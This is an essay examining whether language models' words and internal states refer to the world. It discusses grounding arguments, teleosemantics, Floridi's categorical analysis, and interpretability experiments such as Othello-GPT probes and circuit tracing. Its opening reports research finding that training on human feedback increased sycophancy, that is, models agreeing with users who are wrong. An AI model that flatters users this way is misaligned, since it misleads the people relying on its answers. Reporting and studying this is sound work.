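Training on human feedback can penalise an accurate answer because it contradicts what the user believes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, increased during such training.

Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that developers often make accuracy an explicit criterion, and they limit their claim to domains where training has emphasised it. A careful rater approves "Canberra" after finding it in a reference book, which lists it because Canberra is the capital of Australia. That fact therefore helps explain why the model was rewarded. This reply works well for capitals, but much less well for questions on which raters are often mistaken or prefer answers that match their own opinions. Sometimes a program checks the answer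 instead, for example by running code the model has written. The reward then doesn't depend on a rater's opinion, though the checking program can also contain mistakes.

If a state turned out to track approval, it would still be about a fact in the world, namely what certain people believe. We would have been wrong about what the state represents. In a 2026 blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the contents of a model's states are "alien" and don't match human concepts.

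*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes to avoid the problem by ignoring the model's training history. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, however it was trained, and any internal state that contributes by tracking capitals has the function of tracking capitals. The engineers need not know that the state exists. Roman concrete, for example, survives in seawater because of minerals that form crack-resistant plates. On this view, forming the plates was the minerals' function, although no Roman could have known about it. The proposal also fits the practice of researchers who study a model's internal states to predict how it will fail at its current task, since they have little reason to care about its past.

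This makes the rater's mistakes irrelevant, but it creates two problems. The same state in the same network could represent something different once a customer starts using the chatbot to write fiction. What the state refers to would also depend on what people want from the model, which leaves the account open to Floridi's later objection that any such reference is second-hand.

### Cameras and robot bodies

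Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can refer to things in the world without a camera or a body, because the right training on text can satisfy both conditions. Nor does adding a camera or a body guarantee reference. A model that learns to match pictures with captions may have learned only how patterns of pixels go with patterns of words. In a system called SayCan, a language model splits an instruction into steps and a robot carries them out, but nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded. Connecting it to the robot therefore didn't change its training history or what its states are about.

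Coelho Mollo and Millière also imagine a device that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime, and a network that learns from such recordings to predict the next moment. The network would have far more information about the world than a model trained on text, but it too would learn by predicting what comes next in a record of other people's dealings with the world. They conclude that the two models differ in degree.

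A body can help a network's internal states refer to things in the world when success in using the body shapes the network. Google's RT-2, for example, learned to turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. Such training favours states that help the robot grasp the right object, and it doesn't require a rater's opinion.

Harnad rejects the whole approach in a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023). He repeats that definitions help only a learner who already knows some words, and estimates that about 1,000 are needed to learn a whole dictionary. The learner has to ground these words directly, by being able to recognise and handle the things they stand for. Blind people can learn a lot about colour from what others tell them because they already have words grounded in their own experience. A language model has no such words, so Harnad thinks its text means something only to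 us. He thinks a robot that could deal with the world as we do might have grounded words.

The example of uranium doesn't answer this, because people who learn about uranium from books have handled plenty of other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model's *complete* dependence on others is a substantial difference. Harnad wants grounding to make words mean something *to* the system, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière ask only whether its states are about something. If Izzy can refer to Peano from his chamber, direct grounding isn't necessary for reference. Harnad could reply that Izzy would never learn to use the screen.

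### Is a causal history enough?

In a comment on the blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that no causal relation, however complicated, amounts to meaning. A thermometer's reading correlates with the temperature, but the thermometer doesn't understand temperature. He thinks Coelho Mollo and Millière simply assume that meaning consists of causal and functional relations. Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, adds that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they work well, and asks how language models differ.

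Part of this objection doesn't apply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, because they don't say that the model understands. They point out that some cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them. They could accept that a controller has very simple states about temperature or pressure.

The rest of the objection is harder to answer. Someone can grant that *g* carries information about capitals, that training kept it for this reason, and that it sometimes goes wrong, and still ask why that makes it *about* capitals. The best reply is that we use the notion of representation for states like this, because it lets us distinguish errors from hardware malfunctions and predict what will happen if we change the state. Anyone who wants more has to say what else brains have, since they too consist of cells with causes and a history. Kryszak raises this question himself. Some philosophers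 answer that brains are conscious, but then the claim that models don't refer depends on the claim that they aren't conscious, which needs its own argument.

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, thinks grounding is something organisms achieve by dealing with a world that matters to them, and that it is a mistake to treat it as a property of representations. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article cites work from 2026.) In his view, a cat following a mouse is already connected to it without any words. A child knows cats from meeting them before she learns the word "cat", which then attaches to the connection she already has. Language can describe this connection but can't pass it on, so a model trained on text gets only the descriptions.

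He also argues that teleosemantics doesn't carry over from frogs to language models. Evolution tests a frog's states against the world, since a frog that gets things wrong goes hungry, but training tests a model's states against text or raters' judgements of text. Any contact with the world during training is therefore the raters'. He adds that "causal ancestry is not causal coupling". A fly controls the frog's cells while it is there, and they stop firing when it leaves, whereas fires are among the remote causes of a model's states about fire but aren't acting on them now.

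To illustrate this, Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars using a model trained on Earth. Their language soon changes, because "outside" now means a deadly near-vacuum and things weigh about 38 per cent of what they did on Earth. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on what the settlers write.

However, reference can't always require present coupling. Peano died in 1932 and acts on nobody's brain today, but we can still think about him. Cojocariu would probably answer that such thoughts rest on other thoughts that we formed through direct contact, which brings him close to Harnad. The Mars example shows that the model's states are out of date, but they can still be about Earth, just as a map of Earth is still a map of Earth when somebody takes it to Mars. The settlers also wouldn't have to retrain a current assistant. They could tell it where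 it is or connect it to their weather station, and its advice would change within the same conversation.

The disagreement is partly about what "grounding" means. If it means an organism's lived contact with things, language models don't have it, and neither Mandelkern and Linzen nor Coelho Mollo and Millière say they do. Cojocariu still has to show that nothing can refer without such contact. His objection about the raters doesn't depend on the definition, and it is the stronger of his objections because it applies even if selection is what makes a state about something. It is weak against *g* if the raters checked their answers in an atlas, but much stronger against a state that training kept because people enjoyed being agreed with.

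## What have experiments found inside language models?

Piantadosi and Hill wanted experiments on a model's internal states to decide whether it has meanings. Researchers can record every number that passes through a neural network, change any of those numbers and see how the output changes, which nobody can do with a brain. The results bear mainly on the first premise of the argument from processing, that GPT-3 works only by statistical patterns in how words occur together. None of these experiments examined GPT-3 itself, but most used networks with the same basic design.

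### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a fact off a network's internal activity. Suppose we want to know whether a network registers that a passage is about a bridge. We run it on thousands of passages, some about bridges and some not, and each time record the list of numbers **x** at one layer. We then train the probe to tell the two kinds of passage apart from **x** alone, and test it on new passages. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

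score = **w** · **x** + b

where training sets the weights **w** and the constant b, and a positive score means "bridge". A nonlinear probe is a small neural network in its own right and can find more tangled patterns.

An accurate probe proves little by itself. The probe may have learned to work out the answer itself from information that the network merely passes along, as a chess player can work out a position from a list of moves. It may be detecting something else that bridge passages share, such as being about cities. And even if the information is there, the network may not use it.

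Interventions test whether the network uses the information a probe finds. Researchers change the network's internal activity so that the probe gives a different reading, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the output changes to match the new reading. If the output stays the same, the network probably wasn't using that information.

### A network trained on Othello moves

In the best-known use of both methods, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so the list of moves doesn't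 directly show who holds a square.

The network, Othello-GPT, has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc. It started with no information about the rules or which squares are adjacent. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

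They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate across all layers.

| Probe | Untrained network | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

If the nonlinear probe had been computing the board from the moves itself, it should have done well on the untrained network too.

They took 1,000 positions and edited the network's activity until the probe's reading of one square changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can reach, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have contained those positions, so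 the network can't have been recalling which moves usually follow them.

A sceptic could still object that finding the board in Othello-GPT required a nonlinear probe. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a comparison with climate models. A climate model may have no variable for jet streams, yet a classifier with enough background knowledge could find them in its dynamics, and nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. Perhaps a probe can likewise find the board in Othello-GPT without the model understanding the board.

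Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect black and white discs. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and it encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move. The same internal activity therefore represents a black disc on one turn and a white disc on the next. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6 per cent of the time. Editing the model's representation of the board also became much simpler, because adding a single vector at each layer was enough to flip a disc. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10.

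Beckmann and Queloz add that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together and roughly reproduce the grid of the board. This is weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues had seen a jumbled version of the grid even in an untrained network. The interventions are a better reply to the sceptic because they show that the network relies on the encoded board when it predicts a move.

The network doesn't always rely on its internal board in the same way. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. A shortcut may be enough when few squares are empty, because most of them are legal moves. Editing the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions, so the network seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

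The finding extends beyond one small network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), which Søgaard co-wrote, tested seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy. But an Othello board has only 64 squares, each with three possible states. The moves also contain everything needed to work out the position, while ordinary text leaves out most of what is going on in the world.

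### From board squares to words

Colour is a simple case in which text describes something outside itself. Søgaard's imaginary radio learned a map of colours from how people use colour words. In 2021 he and colleagues, led by Mostafa Abdou, looked for such a map in BERT, a Google model trained on text alone. As Li and colleagues describe the study, the geometry of BERT's internal activity for colours corresponded to a standard three-dimensional colour space. So text alone can convey some of the structure of colour. The correspondence is only a correlation, though, so it doesn't show that BERT uses the structure.

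Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a network that connect words to a described scene. They used transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what people are doing, such as "takes book from mother". They coded each word as two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so any link the network made between "book" in a note and "book" in speech had to come from training.

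The test measured how surprising a spoken word was, using the same quantity as the training penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that word. In one example, a note records that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". "Book" should be less surprising as the next word here than after a note about a toy. Wu and colleagues tested 100 nouns in ten contexts each, with the other 99 nouns as mismatches, and repeated the training from five random starting points.

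The matching note made the word less surprising, and this effect grew during training. If the effect came from counting which tokens appear near each other, the words with the most frequent pairings should have gained the most. That pattern strengthened early in training, then weakened while the effect kept growing. In an LSTM, an older type of network, the pattern grew stronger during training, but the matching note had almost no effect.

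Wu and colleagues traced the effect to a few attention heads in the middle layers. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current position, and these heads carried information from the word in the note to the point where the network predicts the spoken word. The researchers switched them off and, for comparison, switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer. They also repeated the experiment with photographs in place of notes, using an image system trained without text.

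| Scene given as | Surprise, all heads on | Random heads off | Linking heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written notes | 4.77 | 4.76 | 5.62 |
| Photographs | 7.69 | 8.11 | 8.96 |

If these are natural logarithms, switching off the linking heads in the first experiment lowered the typical probability of the right word from about 0.85 per cent to 0.36 per cent. In the photograph experiment, switching off random heads also did some damage, but switching off the linking heads did about three times as much.

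Wu and colleagues call this symbol grounding, in Harnad's sense. That is too strong for the written notes, which are also text, so the heads connect symbols to other symbols, as Harnad's dictionary does. They concede that this can be seen as "symbol binding". The photographs come closer to what Harnad wanted, but a network that receives photographs is no longer learning from text alone. The experiments do show that predicting the next token can produce a specific mechanism for using the scene to choose a word, although nobody trained the network to connect the two.

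### What text leaves out

The review *Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes approaching Harnad's question in another way, by comparing the concepts of models that lack grounding with those of grounded systems. If there are no measurable differences, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for the behaviour in question.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found differences between how language models and people rate words. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 words, four times each, with the same instructions people had received. They did not look inside the models. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven of the rated features were general, such as how pleasant or exciting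 a word is, six concerned the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling, and five concerned movements of parts of the body.

The table shows the number of features on which Xu and colleagues found no sign that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

| Features | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
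| Sensory (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because people's ratings vary a good deal and a model that produced ratings close to the average would agree with most individuals better than they agree with each other. This makes it notable that GPT-3.5 and PaLM, the two models trained only on text, still fell short on every sensory and motor feature.

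GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images, and this seems to have helped. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features that people's ratings link most closely to sight. The strength of that link accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of images, since the companies disclose little about training and the newer models differ in other ways. GPT-4 also agreed with people about touch more than they agreed with each other, although it has no sense of touch. Xu and colleagues suggest that what a model learns from images may carry over to touch.

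It is less clear what a poor rating shows. A network could contain information about smell and still be bad at expressing it as a number. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance on this kind of task. Either the training taught the models to report information they had already learned from text, or the ratings supplied information they lacked.

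Overall, the results fit Piantadosi and Hill's claim that a model can have part of a concept and lack other parts. They are not a good test of Harnad's view that a model's words mean nothing to it without some grounding, because he could hold that view even if the model's ratings were perfect. Someone born without a sense of smell, for example, could learn from other people that roses score high for smell and bricks score low.

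### Tracing how a large model reaches an answer

Large models are harder to examine than Othello-GPT because a single neuron usually helps represent many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite a layer's activity as a much longer list, in which only a few entries are active at once. Many of these entries, called features, correspond to something recognisable. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

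Circuit tracing, also from Anthropic, follows how such features affect each other. It replaces parts of the model with more interpretable components, trained to approximate what the originals compute (*WASD*, 2026). For each prompt, it then produces a graph that runs from the prompt's tokens through the active features to the candidates for the next token, with weighted arrows showing how much each node contributes to those it points to (*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, 2026).

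Beckmann and Queloz report that this method showed Claude 3.5 using several paths to add 36 and 59. One path produced an estimate of about 92. Others computed how the sum must end, with one giving a last digit of 5 and another giving 95 as the last two digits. Together they made 95 the most likely answer. The model neither used the method children learn at school nor retrieved a stored answer to "36 + 59". If GPT-3 added in a similar way, that might help explain why it was good at adding short numbers and much worse with long ones.

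Another example looks more like word association. When Claude 3.5 was given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path in the model started from words like "plays" and "sport" and raised the scores of sports in general, including football. A second path started from the name, raised the score of "basketball" and lowered the scores of the alternatives, and the two paths added together produced the right answer.

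To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, one can first work out that the state is Texas. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, looked for such intermediate steps in attribution graphs for 100 prompts about capitals. Researchers had previously sorted the features in each graph into meaningful groups by hand, which is slow, so Patel and colleagues had a language model sort them using descriptions of the features. For 97 of the prompts, it produced a group that matched the intermediate step. A model could answer without this step if it had simply memorised the answer to each question.

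This is good evidence that the intermediate step is present, but the same doubt applies to a group of features as to a probe until someone changes the group and the answer changes too. The graphs are also incomplete. They describe a replacement for the model, and researchers leave out weaker contributions to keep the graphs readable. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to how Google's Gemma-3 handles images, adds features to the graph only until those included account for 80 per cent of the total influence. Even so, building the graph for a simple question about one picture takes 20 minutes on a powerful chip.

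### General methods and narrow rules

Finding structure inside a model doesn't show that the model has learned a general principle. The clearest case of a network that did learn one is a tiny, one-layer network that Neel Nanda and others trained to add numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which goes once round the clock and ends at 13. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, the network first memorised its training examples and failed on all other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the other sums right too.

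By then it was treating numbers as rotations of a circle. To add a and b, it gave each possible answer c a score that we can write, in simplified form, as

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Each k stands for a circle that turns at a different speed. The network used five, but two are enough to show why it needed more than one. With k = 1 and k = 20 as example values, three of the candidates for 55 + 71 score as follows.

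| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.998 | 1.58 |

The slow circle barely separates 13 from 14, and the fast one barely separates 13 from 30, but the total is clearly highest for 13. The method works for every pair of numbers, including pairs absent from training. The network learned this method only when training also penalised large parameters, a penalty that favours compact solutions.

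Othello-GPT is much less tidy. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to describe each of the 2,048 neurons in one layer by a short rule about particular squares, and succeeded with 913. They cite an earlier example of such a rule, from another layer: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The network seems to have a large number of these local rules, whereas a person who knows Othello applies one rule about trapping discs everywhere on the board.

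Singh and colleagues also silenced the neurons that respond to a particular pattern and checked whether the network still predicted the move that the pattern makes legal. Outside the middle of the board, the move lost more than 99 per cent of its probability in 7.7 per cent of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in only 0.8 per cent of cases. These neurons therefore affect the predictions, but the loss was usually smaller, so other mechanisms must contribute.

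These local rules are compatible with an internal model of the board, because many of them describe how to update the board or what to predict from it. People sometimes present them as an alternative to such a model. The rules do count against the more ambitious claim that the network has worked out the general rule of Othello.

Large models show a similar mixture when researchers alter a familiar task. Beckmann and Queloz describe studies of simple logical arguments, in which researchers found a circuit that responds to an argument's form, whatever its subject. But other mechanisms respond to whether the statements are plausible, and these can override the circuit. For example, a model is more likely to accept "All apples are edible fruits, and all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits" than "All apples are vegetations, and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are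 institutions", although both arguments are valid if apples exist.

Beckmann and Queloz also report an experiment in which Merullo and others separated the parameters that matter across many different inputs from those that matter only for a few. Removing the second kind greatly reduced a model's ability to recite passages and to answer factual questions from memory, but left most of its logical reasoning intact. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a language model is a "motley mix" of memorised passages, shortcuts and more general methods, often working in parallel on the same question. If so, it is a mistake to ask whether a model as a whole works by word association, because it may do so for one question but not for another.

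### Is an internal structure understanding?

These findings are strong evidence against the word "only" in the first premise of Floridi and Chiriatti's argument. Othello-GPT was trained just on sequences of tokens, but its predictions depend on an internal encoding of the board, which it never received as input. The evidence for large models is less complete, but it includes intermediate steps and partial methods of addition, which are more than associations between words. Floridi and Chiriatti could still be right about particular answers. Nobody has traced how GPT-3 continued the question about feet and shoes, for example, so word association may have produced that answer.

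These experiments can also distinguish between systems that give the same replies in conversation. Blockhead, the imaginary machine that looks up every reply, could make the same moves as Othello-GPT. But it would have no encoded board to edit, and changing one stored reply would not alter the others. This difference should matter to anyone who argues that Blockhead's way of producing answers shows it isn't intelligent.

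Whether the difference amounts to understanding depends on how understanding is defined. Beckmann and Queloz start from the view that understanding means grasping connections, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding. In conceptual understanding, one internal feature connects many descriptions of the same thing, as with the Golden Gate Bridge. Understanding the state of the world means connecting such features into facts and keeping those facts up to date, as Othello-GPT does with its board. Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with a rule that generates them, as in the clock arithmetic. They argue that each kind has a counterpart in the mechanisms researchers have found, but that these mechanisms differ greatly from human thought.

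Their account makes the question testable, but someone with a different view of understanding can accept every experimental result and still reject the conclusion. Searle could carry out Othello-GPT's calculations by hand in his room. The numbers on his scratch paper would then encode the board, and if someone changed a few of them, his next move would fit the altered position. He might still not know that he was playing a game. Defenders of the systems reply would again say that he is only part of the system, and probing can't settle whether he or they are right.

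The experiments also do not settle what it takes for an internal state to be about a board or a bridge. Beckmann and Queloz draw partly on the theory that training gives a state its function by selecting it, while Floridi regards such internal structures as patterns among representations.

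## Do language models only borrow their meaning from people?

In 2020 Floridi and Chiriatti did not explain why a system that works by statistical patterns could not understand what it writes. Floridi published an explanation in December 2025 with two new co-authors, Jia and Tohmé. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, they argue that a model's words are about the world only because people wrote the text it learned from and other people read its output. They can accept most of what researchers have found inside models, because they hold that even an internal state that tracks something in the world does so at second hand.

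### Two routes to an answer

Suppose Alice wants to know what plants need for photosynthesis. She can read a textbook and interpret what it says, or she can type the question into a chatbot. A program then splits her question into tokens, the model computes an output, and Alice interprets that output. Floridi and colleagues treat these as two routes from the same question to the same kind of result, a set of propositions, which are claims that are true or false of the world. The output "Paris" is only a string of five letters until someone reads it as the claim that Paris is the capital of France, and in their account the reader is always a person.

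Alice also has a connection to the world that doesn't go through text, since she can see and touch plants. The diagram of the two routes shows this connection as an arrow labelled "experience", which the model's route lacks.

They set all this out in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures by the arrows between them. What matters here is that an arrow can lead to more than one result. Alice can word her question in several ways, the model can answer the same wording differently each time, and a reader can take one answer in two senses. Each route therefore ends in a set of propositions. If h is Alice's situation, including her question and what she already knows, P_human(h) is the set that an ideally careful person could draw from reliable content. P_AI(h) is the set that people would read into the model's output. The model's route is sound when

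P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that everything in P_AI(h) is also in P_human(h). A hallucination is any proposition that breaks this condition. For Alice's question, the human set says that photosynthesis needs light, carbon dioxide and water.

| Model's answer | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Light, carbon dioxide and water | yes | yes |
| Light and carbon dioxide | yes | no |
| Light, carbon dioxide and soil | no | no |
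| A refusal to answer | yes | no |

If the condition required the two sets to be equal, "light and carbon dioxide" would fail, although everything in it is right. A refusal is sound because it contains no propositions, and the empty set is a subset of every set.

People with different needs may type the same words. If a pupil revising photosynthesis and a gardener with a new pot plant both ask what a plant needs, soil belongs in the gardener's set but not in the pupil's. An answer safe for both can contain only what the sets share, such as light and water. For ambiguous prompts, Floridi and colleagues define a stricter standard as the overlap of P_human(h) across every situation h that could have produced the prompt.

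### Unsupported is not the same as false

The soundness condition compares an answer with the evidence, which can be wrong. If every reliable textbook contained the same mistake, a model that repeated it would be sound even though its answer was false. A correct answer can also fail the condition. Floridi and colleagues describe a customer who asked the support chatbot of the payments company Klarna how to write some Python code. The chatbot answered correctly from its general training, but they count the answer as a failure because nothing in Klarna's customer-service material supported it. In their terms, a hallucination is an unwarranted answer, which may still be true by accident or by some other standard.

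The Klarna case also shows that an answer's soundness depends on which human content is chosen as evidence. The same answer about Python would be sound if the human content came from a programming manual. Floridi and colleagues describe this content both as a library of everything on the internet, mistakes included, and as the reliable sources that a well-informed person would use. If it is everything on the internet, even the answer "soil" may be sound, because people long believed that plants feed on soil, and the claim can still be found in old books.

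They would also have to decide how much their ideal person can work out from the content. When a model solves a mathematical problem that no mathematician had solved, no book contains the solution, so the solution counts as a hallucination unless the ideal person could have found it too.

Oddly, a reader's mistake can also count as the model's hallucination. The reader's interpretation is part of the model's route, so if Alice misreads an ambiguous answer, she adds a false proposition to P_AI(h). Floridi and colleagues accept this and list interpretation as one of six places where the routes can diverge, along with tokenisation, the choice of training data, the training itself, ambiguous prompts and random sampling.

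None of this depends on whether models have grounding. P_human(h) comes only from consulting and interpreting content, not from experience, so someone who had never seen a plant could arrive at the same set as Alice. The condition can therefore be useful even if Floridi and colleagues are wrong about meaning.

They do connect the two topics when they claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They say a model without grounding has no independent way to check whether "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" is true or merely plausible. That may help explain why models make such mistakes, but it doesn't show that the mistakes are inevitable. By the paper's definition, a model that refused every question would never hallucinate, and one that refused whenever its evidence was weak would hallucinate less.

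### Getting round the grounding problem

Floridi and colleagues argue that language models get round Harnad's grounding problem without solving it:

1. People have connected their words to the world, and the text they write carries the results.
2. A model works only on content that people have made, and has no connection to the world of its own.
3. So a model does not ground its words. It reuses grounding that people have already done.

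They distinguish three kinds of grounding. *Perceptual* grounding comes from sensing and handling things. Someone who writes that snow is white has usually seen snow and felt how cold it is. *Causal-informational* grounding is a reliable chain of causes from the thing, here snow, to the word. *Normative-social* grounding comes from belonging to a community whose members give each other reasons. Others can ask the writer to justify her claim that snow is white. In their view, a language model has none of these kinds of grounding.

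Floridi and colleagues describe the difference with an idea from the logician Alfred Tarski, who gave the example "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white." The first half mentions a sentence in quotation marks, and the second half uses the same words to talk about snow. Going from the mention to the use is called disquotation, and people do it whenever they check a sentence against the facts. Floridi and colleagues say that a model never takes this step. It finds patterns in sentences that people have used and arranges the words in new combinations, which they call "re-quotation". On this view, a model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, but not that it is.

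Piantadosi and Hill argued that a model can have meanings because its internal states play roles like those of human concepts. Floridi and colleagues agree that models contain systematic relations between representations. But they reply that human concepts get their roles partly from bodily experience and social practice, so the relations in a model are only "shadows" of meaningful language.

This reply shows that a model's concepts differ from ours, but Piantadosi and Hill already accepted that a model may have only part of a concept. Floridi and colleagues would have to show that the part a model can learn from text is not meaning at all, which is implausible for some words. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out, the meaning of "and" probably consists entirely in the inferences it allows, such as from "it is cold and dark" to "it is dark". A model that has learned all of those inferences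 would not need to know anything about snow or bodies to grasp the word's meaning.

### Two ways to borrow a meaning

Ant tracks that happen to spell out a sentence mean something only to a reader. Alice got the word "quark" from physicists, but her word refers to quarks whether or not anyone reads it. Both meanings are borrowed in a sense, and Floridi and colleagues do not distinguish the two cases. They treat a model's output like the ant tracks when they say that the reader supplies its meaning, but their claim that the model inherits structure from people who had grounded their words makes the output sound more like Alice's "quark".

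Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random starting parameters happen to be exactly those of a fully trained model. It would write the same text, and readers would interpret that text in the same way. If readers supply all the meaning, the two networks' outputs are equally meaningful. Coelho Mollo and Millière believe instead that meaning comes from a history of training, so only the trained network has any, though the other could soon acquire some through further training. Floridi and colleagues would give both networks the same P_AI(h), even though only the trained one has inherited anything from human authors.

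The distinction matters for Floridi and colleagues' reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, who argue that training can give a model's internal states the function of tracking things in the world. Floridi and colleagues answer that this tracking is "parasitic" on the grounding in the training text, and that "inheritance is not possession". But Coelho Mollo and Millière had already said that the connection runs through people. They ask whether a model's states are about anything, and explaining how the states came to be about something does not show that they aren't, just as inheriting a house does not stop an heir from owning it.

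People rely on second-hand connections all the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière use uranium as an example, and add quarks and ancient cities in their 2026 blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Floridi and colleagues don't deny that people learn this way. Their list of ways to learn that Paris is the capital of France includes looking at maps and reading documents. They also discuss Guy Dove's argument that human memory for meanings is only partly grounded in the senses, and that language lets us think about things far beyond our experience.

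So a model's connection to Paris can't be disqualified for being second-hand. The remaining difference is that people also have many first-hand connections, to snow, cups and other people, while a model trained on text has none. This difference doesn't by itself show that the model's "Paris" refers to nothing. Alice can refer to quarks without ever having touched one, and it is not obvious how touching snow helps her do so.

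The diagram can't supply that argument, although Floridi and colleagues say it shows formally that models lack the link. They left the experience arrow out of the model's route because they believe models have no experience, so leaving it out only restates that belief. The diagram also has no arrow from the world to the text that people write, yet their account assumes that the world shaped that text. Adding this arrow creates a path from the world through text and training to the model.

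Coelho Mollo and Millière describe some of the information that passes along this path. In "Veni, vidi, vici" ("I came, I saw, I conquered"), the verbs follow the order of the events. Words for things that belong together also tend to appear close together. A network that learns how words are arranged therefore learns something about how the world is arranged. Whether this is enough for meaning is disputed, and we can't settle that by choosing which arrows to draw.

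### Photographs, thermometers and robots

Floridi and colleagues treat all other input to a model the same way they treat text. They see a photograph as a record that people made with a camera, and search results, database entries and program output as more content for the model to process. When Wu and colleagues found that a network had learned to link words to photographs, Floridi and colleagues saw this as a pattern between two sets of representations, with no connection to the world itself.

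They also cite a 2024 study by Jones, Bergen and Trott, which found that models trained on images are sensitive to some features of pictures but differ from people on others, such as an object's orientation and what someone could do with it. This evidence adds little to their argument, because they would deny that the models had grounding even if the models' results had matched people's exactly.

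Some tools return content that people didn't make. Suppose a chatbot gets a reading from a weather station showing that it was minus four degrees at three in the morning. People built the thermometer and chose the scale, but the air temperature determined the number. On a warmer night, the chatbot would have received a different number and given a different answer. Nobody wrote the reading, so it doesn't fit the paper's definition of content as text by human authors. It also arrives through a reliable channel from the world, which is what Floridi and colleagues mean by causal-informational grounding.

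This may not be enough for the chatbot's states to be about the temperature. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, training must also have selected those states because they carry information about it. But the chatbot isn't just reusing a connection that an author already made. Floridi and colleagues limit their analysis to models that answer one question at a time without experience of the world, and they add that "iterating ungrounded steps does not yield grounding". That is true if every step is ungrounded, but the thermometer gives us reason to doubt that every step is.

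Robots are a harder case for them. They give robots and image models as examples of what a partial solution to the grounding problem would look like, since such systems might develop limited connections of their own. But they then conclude that current robots don't have such connections either, because a robot processes digital data from its sensors and lacks "experiential access".

In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe newer systems that make it harder to maintain that models only borrow their meaning from people. Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence learn from images, language, the positions of the robot's body and records of its movements. As with RT-2, training favours internal states that help the robot act successfully. If the robot drops a cup, the action has failed whether or not anyone interprets the result.

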